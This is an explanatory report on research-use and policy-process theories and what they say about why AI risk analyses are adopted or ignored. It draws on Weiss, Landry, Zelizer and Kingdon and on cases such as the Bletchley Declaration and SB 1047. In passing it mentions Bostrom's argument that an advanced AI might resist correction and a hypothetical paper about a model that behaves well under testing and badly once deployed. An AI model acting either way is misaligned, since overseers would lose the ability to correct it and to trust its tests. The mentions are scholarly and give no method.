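# Why some AI risk analyses are adopted and others ignored: research-use and policy-process theories

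## What does it mean to use an AI risk analysis?

An AI risk analysis is a report, paper or scenario arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm, often before anyone has observed it. Academics, think tanks, campaigners and AI companies have published many of them over the past decade or so. Some have influenced laws, company policies and the words officials use, while others with similar ambitions and often similar arguments have had almost no influence.

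In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. But in September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that drew on much the same warnings and would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against such harm.

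Two fields of research bear on the difference. Research on "knowledge utilization" began when the American government started paying for social science on a large scale and people wondered whether anyone used the results. Political scientists, meanwhile, developed theories of how policy gets made. The two groups have mostly worked separately, a complaint that Daviter (2015) repeats in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*. Neither group had AI in mind, and applying their ideas to it requires some care, because they typically study findings about schools or clinics, whereas an AI risk analysis is often an argument about something that has not happened yet.

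Uptake is any traceable use of an analysis by a government, an AI developer or an international body, not just attention to it. In March 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on more powerful language models, and newspapers around the world covered it. Kayser-Bril (2026), a journalist at the campaigning research group AlgorithmWatch, points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that none of the executives who signed the letter then stopped work on such models. Readership figures and academic citations are also weak evidence of use. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, found that citation studies had revealed comparatively little about effects outside universities. Citation indexes also miss some uses, since an official may act on an idea whose source she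 has long forgotten.

### Weiss's seven models

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who spent years studying how American agencies dealt with research, thought many social scientists were disappointed because they looked for only one kind of use. In 1979 she described seven kinds. AcaWiki's online summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, sets them out with page references.

In the *knowledge-driven* model, the existence of knowledge is enough to start a sequence from basic research to applied research, development and application. Weiss thought this rare in social science, where findings seldom compel action or turn into a technology that others can copy. The best AI example is a technique rather than an argument. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about machines with badly specified goals, published a method for training systems on human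 preferences. Developers later made it a standard step in building chatbots.

In the *problem-solving* model, someone facing a decision lacks a piece of information, research supplies it, and the decision follows. A developer uses research this way when it pays outside testers to find out whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, provided that a bad result could stop the release. According to Weiss, this kind of use requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and do not offend strong political interests. She called the hope that these conditions regularly coincide "wildly optimistic".

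In the *interactive* model, researchers pool what they know with journalists, planners, politicians, interest groups and aides, and they try to make sense of a problem together, often before the research is complete. The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models resembled this. Academics chaired working groups, and companies, civil society groups and officials commented on successive drafts.

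Often, though, people have taken sides before any research reaches them, and they use it to support their position. This is the *political* model. During the fight over SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models (quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The bill's supporters cited eminent computer scientists who feared such casualties. Weiss did not dismiss this use, since research has a better chance of affecting the outcome when people are already on the side it supports.

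In the *tactical* model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency under criticism can reply that it has commissioned a study. It can also gain prestige by associating with well-known researchers, or fund enough academics that they defend its budget. A government that responds to demands for an AI law by appointing an expert panel on AI risk gains time whatever the panel concludes.

Weiss believed that most social research works through *enlightenment*, in which concepts and general ideas gradually spread through the informed public and change how people think about an issue. This happens without any particular finding changing a particular policy. A minister with no technical training who asks whether a model is "aligned" has absorbed a concept from AI risk research, even if she has never read any.

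In her last model, research is *part of a society's wider intellectual life* and follows the same fashions as everything else, so policy influences research as much as the reverse. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators, journalists, funders and researchers all turned to AI risk within months. A paper and a speech from 2023 may therefore resemble each other because both responded to ChatGPT.

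### Three types of use, and knowledge creep

Three types of use are enough for most purposes. Instrumental use means that an analysis directly changes a particular decision, as in the knowledge-driven and problem-solving models. Conceptual use means that an analysis changes how people understand a problem without settling a particular decision, as in the enlightenment and intellectual-life models. Symbolic use means that someone cites an analysis to justify a position they already hold or to delay a decision, as in the political and tactical models. The interactive model does not fit neatly into any one type because it describes how people arrive at a use, and that use can be of any type.

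The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) uses a different typology, which lists tactical and symbolic use separately and adds "imposed" use, where a rule obliges people to apply research. A law requiring AI developers to act on published risk assessments would be an example, and this kind of use can reasonably count as instrumental. The Council also acknowledged that such typologies work badly in practice, because the categories overlap, nobody can observe an official's thinking, and officials themselves probably cannot say which kind of use they are making.

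Daviter objects to the three types and proposes four, based on two separate questions: whether people use knowledge concretely or conceptually, and whether they use it for its substance or for strategy. In the added type, organizations use knowledge both conceptually and strategically, to establish or contest who has authority over an issue. For example, which ministry gets authority over AI may depend on whether AI is classified mainly as a consumer-protection problem or a national-security problem. Each ministry then has a reason to favor analyses that classify the problem its way, which goes beyond using them to justify a decision already made.

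*Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) gives some figures on how common each type of use is. Weiss and her colleagues asked 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions. Eleven percent said never, 22 percent said not consciously, and 10 percent said yes but could not describe how. Another 50 percent described general uses, such as keeping up with the field or setting direction. Only 7 percent gave specific uses, although interviewers pressed them repeatedly. One federal official said that data showing outpatient services could treat most alcoholics had moved his institute's emphasis away from hospital care.

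Weiss was struck by the large group in between, who read, went to presentations, and absorbed the material into their experience. She called this slow route *knowledge creep*. A companion term, *decision accretion*, describes how many policies form through small steps in many offices, with no meeting at which anybody chooses, though someone may ratify the result later. When there is no moment of decision, nobody can apply a report to the decision, but staff still act on what they know, which may include research. An AI developer's safety policy could grow in the same way if engineers pick a test, a later team copies it, and a published policy eventually makes it official.

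These were self-reports by mental health officials in the 1970s, so the percentages should not be applied to AI ministries. The general pattern has held up better. Conaway, a former head of research at the Massachusetts education department, likewise thinks conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use and far harder to measure.

Knowledge creep is hard to refute as an explanation. Weiss later suggested that decision makers might need five or ten years or more to respond to accumulating evidence, so for the first several years an analysis that is creeping looks the same as one that everyone has ignored. She also conceded, as Daviter notes, that the term was largely a descriptive metaphor and that little was known about the mechanism behind it. Bad ideas creep as well as good ones, and Weiss warned that the process could amount to "endarkenment" because the versions that spread are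 often oversimplified or wrong.

### The ladder of use

The types describe what kind of use took place. In 1980, the political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky proposed a scale with seven rungs to describe how far the use went. The table applies their scale to an imaginary analysis arguing that AI developers should report serious incidents to a public authority.

| Rung | What has happened | The imaginary analysis |
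|---|---|---|
| Reception | The analysis reaches the user | It sits in an official's inbox |
| Cognition | The user reads and understands it | The official can explain the proposal |
| Reference | It changes how the user thinks | The official starts to regard AI failures as events that someone should count |
| Effort | The user tries to get it into policy, even without success | The official drafts a reporting clause |
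| Adoption | It influences the policy itself | The legislature passes the clause |
| Implementation | The policy becomes practice | The authority opens a channel and developers file reports |
| Impact | The practice brings benefits | The authority spots a recurring failure and developers fix it |

Policymakers who receive an AI risk analysis (reception) and understand it (cognition) have only paid attention to it. Uptake starts when the analysis changes their minds (reference), provided there is evidence of the change. A bill based on the analysis also counts as uptake, even if it fails, because it shows that someone tried to act on the analysis (effort).

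Scholars define the rungs differently. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001), which used a six-rung version to survey Canadian scholars, defined "reference" as a citation in practitioners' reports and strategies. An analysis that a civil servant cites in a footnote has reached the third rung by that definition, but may not have got past the second by Knott and Wildavsky's. Landry and colleagues also treated the scale as cumulative, with each rung building on the one below. Davies and Nutley object that staged models imply that research passes through every stage in order, with about the same effort each time, and that they favor instrumental use over conceptual use. The objection seems right for legislation in particular, because legislators can reach adoption without cognition when they copy a clause from another country's law and have never heard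 of the analysis behind it.

A single analysis or proposal can also be on different rungs for different users, so a claim that it was "used" needs to specify by whom. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on fifteen measures that would produce evidence about AI risk. One was incident reporting by developers of the most advanced systems. The EU had enacted a requirement, Brazil's senate had passed a bill with one but the bill was not yet law, and Canada, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had none. The comparison covers laws, not the influence of any particular paper, but it shows the same idea at adoption in the EU, at effort in Brazil and somewhere lower in the other five countries. Users can differ even within one state, as when California's legislature adopted SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it. Companies can also differ from governments.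 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to risk assessments that few governments required.

### From *Superintelligence* to the Bletchley Declaration

The vocabulary of the Bletchley Declaration is probably the clearest case of conceptual use in this field. The signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that hardly any diplomat would have understood ten years earlier.

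In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and might resist correction. He called the task of preventing this the "control problem". The word "alignment" comes more from related work of the same period. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote about "value alignment", and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in California, wrote a research agenda on aligning superintelligence with human interests.

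The ideas then appeared in official documents in stages. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI that described superintelligent machines beyond human control, with extinction as the worst outcome, and concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. On the ladder, the White House had reached cognition but declined to go further. In September 2021 the British government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the *Financial Times* about how few people worked on alignment, and two months later the government put him in charge of its new taskforce on advanced AI. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, spoke of the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely. A week later, one of the discussions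 at the Bletchley summit was about loss of control.

So we can trace the words, their dates, and at least one person who carried them into government. The nine-year gap also fits Weiss's guess about how long creep takes. The specific contribution of Bostrom's book is much harder to establish. The Declaration cites no research, and governments negotiated it in private. The worry is also older than the book, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about machines whose purposes differ from ours. Other people were writing about alignment in 2014, so even without *Superintelligence*, officials might have picked up the vocabulary from them, perhaps later or in a different form.

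The meaning also changed along the way. "Alignment with human intent" is closer to the language of AI developers than to Bostrom's. By 2022, researchers at OpenAI had described training chatbots to follow instructions as aligning them with users' intent, a much more modest aim than restraining a superintelligence. A government could sign the Declaration with either idea in mind, and that ambiguity may have made it easier to sign. The signatories accepted no binding duties, so the Declaration is evidence that governments had adopted a way of describing the problem, but little more. Creep can explain why the words were familiar by 2023, but not why governments acted on them that year rather than in 2019.

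### Who is using AI risk claims strategically?

People on opposing sides of AI policy debates make accusations of symbolic use, and both sides cite the history of tobacco.

Kayser-Bril begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to unwelcome findings by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic: they play up distant catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it. In 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, a law with real costs for these firms. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of a statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American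 companies had drawn up. In Daviter's terms, Kayser-Bril is accusing the companies of both conceptual and strategic use, because he claims they redefined the problem to influence who would be in charge of it.

The evidence is mostly about timing and who benefited. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed that a story worked and kept telling it. Some of his chronology is also doubtful. He writes that American government documents from around 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the White House report of that year did mention extinction, though only to dismiss it. He also says von der Leyen pushed to water down the AI Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission's main proposal to loosen it came in November 2025.

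SB 1047 is the best answer to Kayser-Bril's charge that talk of catastrophe protects AI companies from regulation. If he were right, a California bill built on catastrophic risk should have suited them, but OpenAI opposed it. Musk, whom Kayser-Bril accuses of having used a similar diversion against a Californian railway, supported it. Later in 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against new AI rules because the discussion of AI's added risks still rested on hypotheticals. That resembles the tobacco industry's older argument that harm was unproven, rather than the diversion Kayser-Bril describes. The fear of losing control of AI also predates the companies, and whether it is right doesn't depend on who repeats it. A weaker version of the charge still stands, in which officials with limited time focus on extinction instead of discrimination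 without anyone having planned it.

Casper and colleagues make the reverse accusation. They say that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" can be a respectable way to do nothing, as the demand for more research was for tobacco. They print three unattributed quotations, from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the Lofgren letter of 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also report that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies.

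Their argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith, though. They say the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others, so a policymaker who waits for proof will neglect the same risks every time. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models or report incidents. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence.

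Defenders of evidence-based policy can reasonably reply that similar wording does not make the two cases similar. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so people who demanded more proof were ignoring proof that existed. Nobody in 2024 had comparable data on mass casualties from AI, so Lofgren's sentence could be both convenient and true. The seventeen authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where policy was "highly committal", and they too called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues want something close to that, but complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in it. They also call the cost of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it, which is a weakness in a paper about evidence.

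Researchers usually judge whether a use was symbolic by its timing. They count it as symbolic if the information enters only after the user has taken a position. Weiss's interviews suggest that this test is cruder than it sounds, because one official described reading research to make up his mind and then looking for more of it to persuade everyone else. Internal company records from the spring of 2023, like those that tobacco firms eventually had to release in litigation, would settle Kayser-Bril's charge. The charge that Casper and colleagues make is easier to check, because people who sincerely want more evidence before they regulate AI should support rules whose main effect is to produce it, and their votes and lobbying records on such rules are public.

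## What predicts whether decision-makers use research?

In the 1970s Nathan Caplan, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, interviewed 204 senior US federal officials about how they used social science. In 1979 he used the term *two-communities theory* for a common explanation of why research is neglected, which is that researchers and policymakers have different values, reward systems and languages. A university promotes researchers for publishing something new that other specialists cannot fault, however long it takes, while a ministry rewards officials for recommendations that fit on a page and arrive before the meeting.

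This problem is severe in AI risk research. Suppose a paper argues that a model could behave well while its developers test it and badly once customers use it. The author wants to know whether that could happen and under what assumptions about training, but a civil servant drafting a law wants to know which test to require, who will run it and what it will cost. The paper probably doesn't answer those questions.

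Caplan's own interviews complicate the two-communities theory, because the officials who used research most were those who could weigh both the scientific and the political side of a problem. Some people also move between the communities. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on training AI with human preferences, became head of AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Journalists, lobbyists, think tanks and legislative aides belong to neither community. The theory's bigger weakness is that it explains only why officials use little research in general, not why they use one analysis and ignore another whose authors speak the same language and face the same incentives.

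In the *supply* explanation, whether decision-makers use research depends on the research itself, such as its methods, topic and quantity. In the *demand* explanation, it depends on the users, who take what they need when they need it. In the *dissemination* explanation, it depends on the effort researchers put into tailoring and presenting their results. The *interaction* explanation includes all of these and adds sustained contact, so it predicts that research is used most where researchers and users deal with each other often.

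### Two Canadian surveys

In early 1998 Landry and colleagues tested these explanations with a postal survey of social scientists at 55 Canadian universities and got 1,229 usable replies (their introduction gives 1,129, apparently a typo). Each scholar reported how often, over the previous five years, practitioners had received their research, understood it, cited it, tried to adopt it, let it influence a decision, and applied it. An answer of "sometimes" or more often counted as reaching that rung of the ladder. For each rung, the team then looked for what distinguished scholars who reached it from those who stopped just below.

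A third of the scholars (412) reported reaching the top rung. The largest loss was at the bottom rung, where 361 (29 percent) had not passed their results to practitioners even sometimes. Another 170 stopped at the third rung, because practitioners had read the work but did not cite it. These scholars were far more optimistic about use than the mental health officials Weiss interviewed, few of whom could name a specific use. The questions differed, but researchers also have an obvious reason to believe somebody applies their work.

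The table shows which factors predicted progress. "Weak" marks results that the team counted as significant even though the printed p-value is above 0.10, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong more than one time in ten.

| Explanation | What the survey measured | Rungs it helped to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Number of publications | Reference, influence |
| Supply | Funding from outside the university | Transmission, cognition (weak), reference, effort |
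| Demand | Focus of projects on users' needs | None |
| Demand | Receptiveness of users, as the researcher saw it | Transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence |
| Dissemination | Tailoring of reports to users | Transmission (weak), effort, application |
| Dissemination | Meetings and events with users | Transmission, reference |
| Interaction | Informal contacts, committees, media appearances | Transmission, cognition (weak) |

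Users' receptiveness was by far the best predictor. A 10 percent rise in the receptiveness index was associated with a 5.5 percent rise in the likelihood of transmission, compared with roughly 1.3 percent for the same rise in tailoring or in meetings. Landry and colleagues concluded that governments should fund users' capacity to receive research before they fund dissemination.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the team never asked any users. The index combined six of the researchers' own opinions, including that practitioners found their work credible and that their findings "reached users at just the right moment to be used". Agreeing with that last statement more or less means saying that somebody used the work, so it is not surprising that the index predicts use. Another of the six statements, that the research took users' needs into account, overlaps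 with the separate question about focusing on those needs. This may be why the separate question predicted nothing.

The survey also explains the first rung, transmission, much better than the later ones. Its model scored 0.42 for transmission and at most 0.20 for any later rung on a rough measure of explanatory power, which cannot exceed 0.75 for yes-or-no outcomes like these. The maximum is lower for the later rungs, but not by enough to account for the gap. Organizations that publish AI risk analyses generally send them to officials, and many employ people to brief legislators. The difference between their analyses that succeed and those that fail therefore probably arises on the later rungs, which the survey explains least well.

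Landry, Lamari and Amara surveyed 833 officials in Canadian government agencies for *The Extent and Determinants of the Utilization of University Research in Government Agencies* (2003). The officials' use of research differed greatly between policy areas. The good predictors of use were the officials' own efforts to acquire research, the adaptation of research to its users, the officials' links with researchers, and the organization they worked in. Again, the characteristics of the research did not explain use, and neither did a focus on users' needs.

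In both surveys, use depended more on the users than on the intrinsic qualities of the research, but the results on contact between researchers and users differed. Among the scholars, the effect of contact faded after the lowest rungs, whereas among the officials, contact predicted use overall. Officials who already value research probably use more of it and know more researchers, so contact could result from their interest rather than cause it. Neither survey can separate these two explanations.

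Health researchers have produced many more studies of this kind. Oliver and colleagues (2014) collected 145 of them in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*. The most common barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. The most common facilitators were collaboration between researchers and policymakers, and better relationships and skills. These counts show how often studies reported a factor, not how much it matters. Oliver and colleagues complained that few of the studies defined "policy" or "evidence", or documented what effect the evidence had.

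AI risk analyses are mostly free online, so access is hardly the obstacle. Lack of relevance and late arrival are more plausible obstacles, although an analysis of a future harm is more likely to reach an official too early than too late. The surveys of health officials provide little evidence about research that arrives before anyone needs it.

### Companies as users

Nearly all of this work concerns governments, but an AI developer can change a model long before any law requires it. Research on firms usually starts from *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, which defines the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it to commercial ends.

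That ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows. A company that does its own research also gains staff who can understand other people's results. A firm therefore can't wait until it needs some knowledge and then buy it. One well-read specialist is not enough either, if the people who build the product can't follow what she tells them. Cohen and Levinthal also described lockout, in which a firm that does not invest early in a fast-moving field fails to see why later developments matter, and so never invests.

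The idea fits AI developers well in one respect. A company with a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities can judge whether a proposed test would work on its own systems and try it, whereas a bank that buys access to another company's chatbot would lack the expertise to do so. On this account, the main corporate users of AI risk analyses would be the few developers that employ safety researchers, and they would use technical analyses more readily than philosophical ones.

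Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity addresses whether a firm can use research for commercial ends, but many AI risk analyses recommend something that costs money, such as delaying a release. Training on human preferences spread through the industry partly because it made chatbots more useful to customers. An argument for delay has no such advantage, and a company may understand it fully and still decline to act on it. Explaining whether firms adopt these analyses therefore also requires an account of their motives.

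### What policy documents cite

Anyone can count citations, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Overton, a British company, makes the counting easier by indexing documents that governments, international bodies and think tanks write for policymakers. Its *Three things we've learned about policy citations* gives two estimates of the share of research articles that policy documents cite. A 2020 study found 3.9 percent of the articles in a large index of journals, and a 2021 study using a different index found 5.8 percent of articles published between 2008 and 2016. The share varies by field, from 47 percent of papers in development studies to 0.1 percent in drama and theatre. Governments also favor local work. The 25 institutions that American government documents cite most are all American, and in Britain the top three are Oxford, University College London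 and Imperial College.

Intergovernmental organizations (IGOs) such as the United Nations and the World Bank cite an even smaller share of research. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) found in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* that IGO documents had cited only 0.71 percent of the papers published since 2015. A paper was much more likely to be cited if its reference list included work that IGOs had already cited. The probability was 0.25 percent for papers with no such references and reached 30 percent for those with more than eight. It also passed 10 percent once any co-author had eight or more policy-cited papers.

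Asatani and colleagues then identified, in each field, the smallest group of scientists who accounted for 30 percent of the policy-cited papers. In climate modeling, that group had 258 people, or 0.62 percent of the field's policy-cited scientists, and many of them had written papers together. To test whether these people had simply picked better topics, the team paired 2,450 climate papers by influential scientists with papers by others that had very similar abstracts. Policy documents cited 50.1 percent of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1 percent of the others.

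Asatani and colleagues suggest that closeness to policymakers explains the gap. Closeness may explain some of it, but the comparison is partly circular because they selected the influential scientists by counting policy citations. Papers with similar abstracts can also differ in quality or in the journal that published them.

AI looks different from climate modeling. In the cluster that the team labeled data science and AI, the group behind 30 percent of the cited papers made up 3.5 percent of the scientists, and the 300 most influential had no clear collaborative core. A newcomer may therefore have a better chance of being heard on AI than on climate. But AI also has fewer established figures who can get a paper cited by several organizations at once. Elsewhere, a paper by an influential scientist is cited by an average of 1.73 times as many organizations as a paper by anyone else.

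Officials often learn about research through someone else's summary. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traces where those summaries come from, using citations among some 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited a policy document without scientific references, it usually came from another government body, whereas documents with such references came most often from think tanks, especially in Congress. The comparison includes only think tanks, governments and intergovernmental organizations as suppliers, and it counts a document as "science-based" if it has even one scientific reference, so it does not show that think tanks do the best science or the most of it.

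Kim and colleagues also found that congressional committees in both chambers drew more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats were in control and more on right-leaning ones when Republicans were. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones; for right-leaning think tanks, the equivalent ratio was a little more than two. Documents that used science were less partisan in their sourcing, mainly because both sides turned to organizations without a clear ideology, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research. The researchers stress that they cannot say whether science reduces the division or whether less contentious topics attract more science.

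If the same pattern holds for AI, the organization that publishes an analysis may affect its uptake as much as anything in the text. A report from a left-leaning think tank could lose most of its readers on a House committee after an election. But the data end in September 2021, before most of the current debate about AI risk.

*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) finds that the research cited in AI policy documents comes mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and that the United States is central to both producing and funding it. They too used Overton, whose method may partly explain this result. Overton recognizes scientific references by matching them to the identifiers that publishers assign to articles. Many of the best-known AI risk analyses are books, think-tank reports, open letters or online essays,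 so a count of journal references will miss many of them even when officials use them.

A paper that no policy document cites may still have been used. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined about 17.5 million documents in Overton's index and found scholarly references in only 7.7 percent of them, with large differences between countries, languages and types of source. Most policy documents, including the Bletchley Declaration, cite no research that the index can detect, though their writers may have read some. Overton warns that officials often cite a news story or blog post about a study instead of the study. Research that reaches officials through private briefings or staff who change jobs leaves no citation.

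The opposite error is to treat every citation as a use. A policy writer may cite a paper she has not read, or add the citation after the decision is made so that the document looks solid. She may also cite a paper to reject it, as the White House did with fears of superintelligence in 2016. An index records each of these as one citation. Citation counts can show which papers and institutions are visible to policy writers, but they are much less informative about whether the research changed any decision.

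### Emails and briefings

To find out whether information changes what policymakers do, researchers have to decide at random who gets it. Schiff and Schiff (2023) did this for AI policy in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed the offices of all of the more than 7,300 American state legislators to invite them to a December webinar on AI.

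The email had six versions, one for each combination of three approaches and two themes (technological competition and ethics). One approach offered expert information, with neutral facts and a fact sheet. Another told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The third, the control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

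Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small for the Schiffs to call either approach better. The ethical theme did as well as the economic one, regardless of party (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity, and among legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

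The percentages are relative, and neither the paper's abstract nor the Schiffs' later summary gives the absolute rates behind them. Those rates matter to someone deciding whether to spend a month on such a campaign. A 34 percent increase means about one more office for every hundred emails if 3 in every 100 control offices engaged, but about ten more if 30 did.

Even a large effect on clicks would be weak evidence of influence on policy. The person who clicks may be an intern, may close the page within seconds, or may disagree with what it says. Registering for a webinar takes more commitment, but people often register for webinars they never attend, and the engagement measure combined all of these actions. On Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, a click is reception and attending a webinar might be cognition, so neither is uptake. The result is also harder to interpret because the control email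 linked to an organization's website, while the others offered material about AI. Part of the increase may only show that legislators' offices would rather read about AI than about a think tank.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tested whether briefings led legislators to publicly cosponsor bills, a more demanding outcome. He described his experiments in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four for each legislator, who got a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion covering all four. For every 20 legislators he talked to, about one cosponsored a bill because of the briefing.

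He repeated the experiment in 2016 and also measured the effect on office mates. Legislators there shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat together and talked all day. Briefing one legislator also made the office mate more likely to cosponsor, with an effect about 60 percent as large as the briefing's direct effect. Christian Fong of the University of Michigan told Grossmann about a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session. That is a small number among hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed 73 percent of the time, so they had little disagreement left.

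Cosponsoring is a public act that a legislator may have to defend, and it counts as effort, the ladder's fourth rung. This makes Zelizer's result better evidence of influence than the Schiffs', although his sample was about a hundredth of the size. But cosponsoring a bill does not change the law. His favorite example was a bill to stop military training courses from using up students' scholarship credits. Hardly anyone could object to it, but it failed because it would have cost the state perhaps half a million dollars.

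The two experiments also differed in who delivered the information. The Schiffs' think tank emailed legislators who did not know it, while Zelizer worked for a caucus that some of the legislators belonged to and sat at a desk outside their offices. His experiments did not vary the messenger, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from the messenger and how much from the content.

### Harms that nobody has observed yet

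Most of this evidence is about problems that already exist. The scholars Landry studied worked in fields such as social work and industrial relations, the bills Zelizer studied addressed veterans' current needs, and Robert Williams had already been jailed.

The findings about users probably carry over best to AI risk analyses. An office without time or technical staff will struggle with a paper on future harms at least as much as with one on present harms, and perhaps more, because it has less to check the paper against. The official who told Weiss about outpatient treatment for alcoholics could compare the data with reports from his own clinics. An official who reads that an AI system might escape its developers' control has to follow the reasoning herself or decide whether to trust the author. That should make reputation and personal contact matter more, which would favor established names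 and institutions whether or not their arguments are better. This is an inference; none of these studies compared observed harms with predicted ones.

It is less clear that stories would work as well. A scenario set in 2030 can have characters and dates, but readers know they are invented. The Schiffs' message about competition with China offers a little encouragement, since it was partly about the future and engaged legislators as much as the message about ethics did. But legislators in 2021 could read about that competition in any newspaper, which was not true of most claims about catastrophic AI risk.

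Zelizer's result is the hardest to apply to AI. He chose veterans' issues because they were relatively nonpartisan, and he warned that cue-taking would probably be much weaker on contested bills, where legislators are already better informed. A bill like SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and members of Congress wrote to the governor about, is far more contested than a scholarship fix. Party may also matter more now. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, starts from the observation that American AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first and may not stay that way. The Schiffs sent their emails in that early period, a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had taken a public position on AI they would later have to defend.

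## Why can a proposal wait for years and then be adopted within months?

Surveys and experiments on research use mostly leave out timing. The political scientist John Kingdon studied it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews in and around the US federal government in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why officials in health and transport suddenly took up some ideas they had ignored for years.

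One of his cases began in 1970, when the physician Paul Ellwood suggested to officials in the Nixon administration that prepaid group medical plans could slow the rise in health costs. Such plans had operated in the United States for decades. Nixon endorsed them about a year later under a new name, health maintenance organizations, and Congress passed a law to promote them in 1973. The plans had hardly changed, but the administration now had to deal with rising health costs and wanted an alternative to Democratic proposals for national health insurance.

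### Garbage cans and streams

Kingdon started from a 1972 article by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who had been studying universities. They described *organized anarchies*, organizations whose members are unsure what they want, only partly understand how the organization works, and take part in some decisions but not others. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for making a choice arrive largely independently. The article compares a meeting to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have brought, and the outcome depends on which ones are there together. A meeting about a new dean may turn into an argument about parking, and a professor who has wanted a computing center for years will propose it as the solution to either. In computer simulations of such organizations, many choices were made without solving any problem.

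Governments are similar enough to these universities for the idea to apply to them too. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, point out that people can frame any policy problem in many ways, that few problems reach the top of the agenda, and that officials often have to choose before they know what they prefer. Kingdon sorted the contents of the garbage can into three largely separate streams.

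The *problem stream* contains the conditions that officials have come to see as problems. They notice these conditions through indicators such as infant mortality rates, through complaints about existing programs, and through focusing events (sudden events, such as accidents, that draw official attention to a problem). Their attention can grow or fade very quickly.

Proposals develop much more slowly, in the *policy stream*. Specialists in agencies, universities, legislative staffs and lobby groups present an idea in a paper or a hearing, listen to objections, revise the idea and try again. Kingdon compared this to a primeval soup, where fragments collide, combine and mostly disappear. Over the years the specialists get used to the ideas that survive, a process he called *softening up*.

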